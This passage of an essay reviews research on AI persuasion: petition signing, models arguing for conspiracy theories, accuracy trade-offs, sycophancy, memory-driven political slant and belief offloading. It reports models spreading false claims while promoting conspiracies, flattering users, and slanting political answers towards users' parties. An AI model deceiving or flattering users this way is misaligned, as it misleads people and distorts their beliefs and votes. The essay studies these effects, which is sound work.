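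People may rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so it would have few chances to argue. Hiding the purpose of an argument may also weaken it. In a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of people chose a sponsored product when they knew that the chatbot would promote some products, compared with 40.7% when the researchers told the chatbot to conceal that it was trying to persuade them.

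Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because no one has to enter an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in real politics. But a campaign that moved opinion by one point would be hard to detect and could still decide a close election if it reached enough voters.

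The same result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI will correct false beliefs. A parent who is sure that a vaccine is dangerous has little reason to ask a chatbot to prove them wrong. The earlier evidence suggested that directional goals affect what people choose to read more than how they weigh an argument they have read. An AI that answers every objection well does not change what people choose to read.

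An AI can also influence people without changing their minds. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults took part in two experiments with models that included GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. A model encouraged some of them to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament, and talked to the others about something non-political. The persuasive conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share who signed with their name and email address by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

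The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, a version that focused on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign. The researchers compared only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation between the two effects. But they also found that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

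Someone who would never ask a machine to challenge their beliefs may happily talk to one that encourages them to act on those beliefs. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers again paid people to have the conversation.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In the conspiracy dialogues, models argued against false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether models could promote such beliefs just as well. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

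| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | -12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | -12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | -11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | -17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | -25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | -18.5 |

The researchers allowed the models to lie in every row except the third. Models arguing for the true side did not consistently change average belief more than models arguing for the false side. The AI's side was chosen at random, so it was no evidence of which side was true (a likelihood ratio of 1). Participants could learn only from the arguments, and many of the factual claims in those arguments were false. When Claude Opus 4.6 promoted a theory, 41% of its factual claims were false, compared with 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro.

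Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about 60% less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but made no detectable difference to how well it argued against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, often because the model ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing facts. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as standard GPT-4o's.

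A model can still mislead people with true statements by leaving out context or by putting two facts side by side so that they suggest a connection. A fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would miss much of this. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory, belief rose by 11 to 12 points without the instruction and by 5 points with it.

GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them instead. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. So developers can build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three companies' models show that they do not always do so. Newer models may be more or less resistant.

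Some of the results favoured the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Afterwards, the researchers told the people who had heard the case for a theory that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. Outside an experiment, though, people may never be told that an AI has misled them.

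People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, they wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share of people willing to post in favour of a theory fell by 24 points when the AI argued against it and rose by at most 9 points when the AI argued for it. Perhaps people worry that sharing something false would hurt their reputation, even when they have privately become more inclined to believe it.

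Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were moved further by it, whichever side it argued for. Trust therefore made them easier both to correct and to mislead. People's politics and religiosity had no reliable relationship with how far the AI moved them. This adds to the evidence that trust matters more than group identity in these dialogues, although many conspiracy theories have little to do with party politics.

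### Persuasiveness and accuracy

A model can become less accurate without being told to lie. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate too. The researchers used an AI model to check 466,769 claims, after comparing some of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate.

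Telling models to focus on facts and evidence raised their average effect on opinions from 8.3 to 10.6 points. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

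The false claims were probably a side effect, not the source of the persuasion. When told to make up information, the model Llama 3.1 405B made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Perhaps models make more mistakes when they have to find a lot to say. If so, a developer could improve accuracy without losing much persuasive power, as the truth instruction did for arguments against conspiracy theories.

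The developer would have to do this, because the audience seems unable to. In the experiments against human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

### Machines that agree with their users

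A person can use a chatbot to defend a belief instead of testing it. In Kunda's account, people adopt a conclusion they want only if they can make a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. A chatbot can supply that case in seconds and, if it agrees with the user, can also seem to be the dispassionate observer. Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with its users or tell them what pleases them, could therefore remove much of this limit.

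Suppose someone is 60% confident of a claim and asks a chatbot about it. They think it would agree 90% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so its agreement raises their confidence to 87%. But if the chatbot agrees with users 95% of the time when they are right and 85% of the time when they are wrong, its agreement is only about 1.1 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, and should raise their confidence to just 63%. People can make this mistake without wanting to believe the claim. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which continued sycophancy can lead even an ideally rational user into delusion, and warning the user is not enough to prevent it.

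Politically slanted answers can have a similar effect. The Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton, recruited 160 American ChatGPT users in five states from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections. Each user's account received the same political questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers from -3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), with no indication of which had used memory.

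With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. It openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. One of those answers went to a Democratic user in Michigan who had said that protecting democracy mattered most. With memory off, ChatGPT answered the same question neutrally. Most of the difference was subtler and seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

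A small slant in emphasis may reflect what the user cares about. Someone who often asks about hospital bills will probably get answers that say more about health policy, which may make one party look better. The audit measured the answers, not what people believed after reading them, and its results are preliminary. But a user who sees only their own answers can't notice the slant, and it could matter more if they ask about politics every week.

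Experiments have produced different results on how much harm sycophancy does. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to agreeable models made people more extreme and more certain, and led them to see themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. In other experiments, people became less willing to repair a personal conflict and more convinced that they were right. They also rated the sycophantic models as less biased. According to *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), Noshin and colleagues found that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens.

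Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found less reason to worry. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI before choosing. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet among participants who talked to it, those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did among participants who had not talked to an AI.

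This makes sense because people usually know the reasons for their own leaning already, so hearing them again adds little, while even a few arguments on the other side may be new to them. On tasks with a correct answer, the AI also made people more accurate. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% wrongly predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI even more agreeable, it no longer clearly brought people together, though it did not push them apart either. People also found this version less useful and less enjoyable, whereas participants in the experiments reviewed above preferred agreeable answers. Perhaps people like some agreement but become suspicious when there is too much.

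Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the best-known experiment on personal conflicts compared a sycophantic AI with one that challenged the user. The sycophantic AI was worse than the challenging one, but it could have been better than no AI. They also cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues. In that experiment, standard models had no effect on attitudes, but deliberately sycophantic ones sometimes did.

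The beliefs and decisions also differed. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed their leaning moments earlier, and few risked losing friends by changing their minds about an investment. Their result is good evidence that a single conversation with a mildly sycophantic AI can improve ordinary decisions, but weaker evidence about someone who spends months discussing their politics, or a quarrel with a relative, with an AI that keeps agreeing. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI ended up nearly as likely to seek advice from it as from close friends and family.

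### When believing a machine is a gain

People who readily believe a machine become better informed only if the machine is right more often than they would have been without it. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces, someone who always followed the AI would have been right 76% of the time instead of 62%. If the AI had been right only half the time, always following it would have lowered their accuracy by 12 percentage points.

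People therefore need to trust reliable machines more than unreliable ones, and they are not very good at this. They accepted many of the wrong fact-checks in the experiments with partisan chatbots, and Costello and colleagues found it easier to mislead people who had more trust in AI.

In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe a deeper kind of reliance, in which a person fully offloads a belief onto an AI. The person holds the belief because of what the AI told them, acts on it, and continues to reason from it later. For example, a newcomer to a city might shop at an expensive supermarket on a chatbot's advice and gradually come to be seen, and to see themselves, as the kind of person who shops there. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

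Forming beliefs this way need not be a fault. A patient who takes a doctor's word, acts on it and remembers it is doing much the same thing, and Hardwig argued that people who refuse to defer to experts end up with worse beliefs. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI does more than pass on someone else's belief, because it can put together a view the user would not have reached alone. But a good doctor also does that when making a diagnosis. The more important difference is that millions of people rely on the same few models, so a change to one could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction.

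Agreement is also weaker evidence when people rely on the same source. If ten friends have each asked the same chatbot, their agreement should count for little more than a single opinion, as with the ten experts who all copied one colleague. If none of them mentions the chatbot, their agreement will look like much stronger evidence than it is.

### What long-run studies would settle

Nobody yet knows whether small changes add up over years of use. If someone has the same conversation every month, each one moves them 10 points, and 40% of the change survives from month to month, their total shift just after each conversation will approach about 17 points. The actual shift could be smaller, because people tire of arguments they have already heard, or larger, because the last part of a change seems to fade slowly.

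To find out, researchers could randomly assign several thousand people to four groups for a year. The first group would use an assistant that remembered earlier conversations, and the second would use one that did not. The third group's assistant would also mention the best evidence against a user's claim whenever it was relevant, and the fourth group would have no assistant. The researchers would record what people asked, to see whether those with the strongest views ever discussed them, and would test everyone's beliefs every few weeks to see how quickly any changes faded.

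The tests should score how accurate people's beliefs are. If they scored only how much beliefs changed, a person who was misled could be counted as a success. They should include questions that divide the parties and equally difficult ones that do not. If people became more accurate only on the neutral questions after a year with an assistant, the researchers could check the conversations to find out why. People who never asked about the divisive topics would need a different remedy from people who asked and were told what they wanted to hear.
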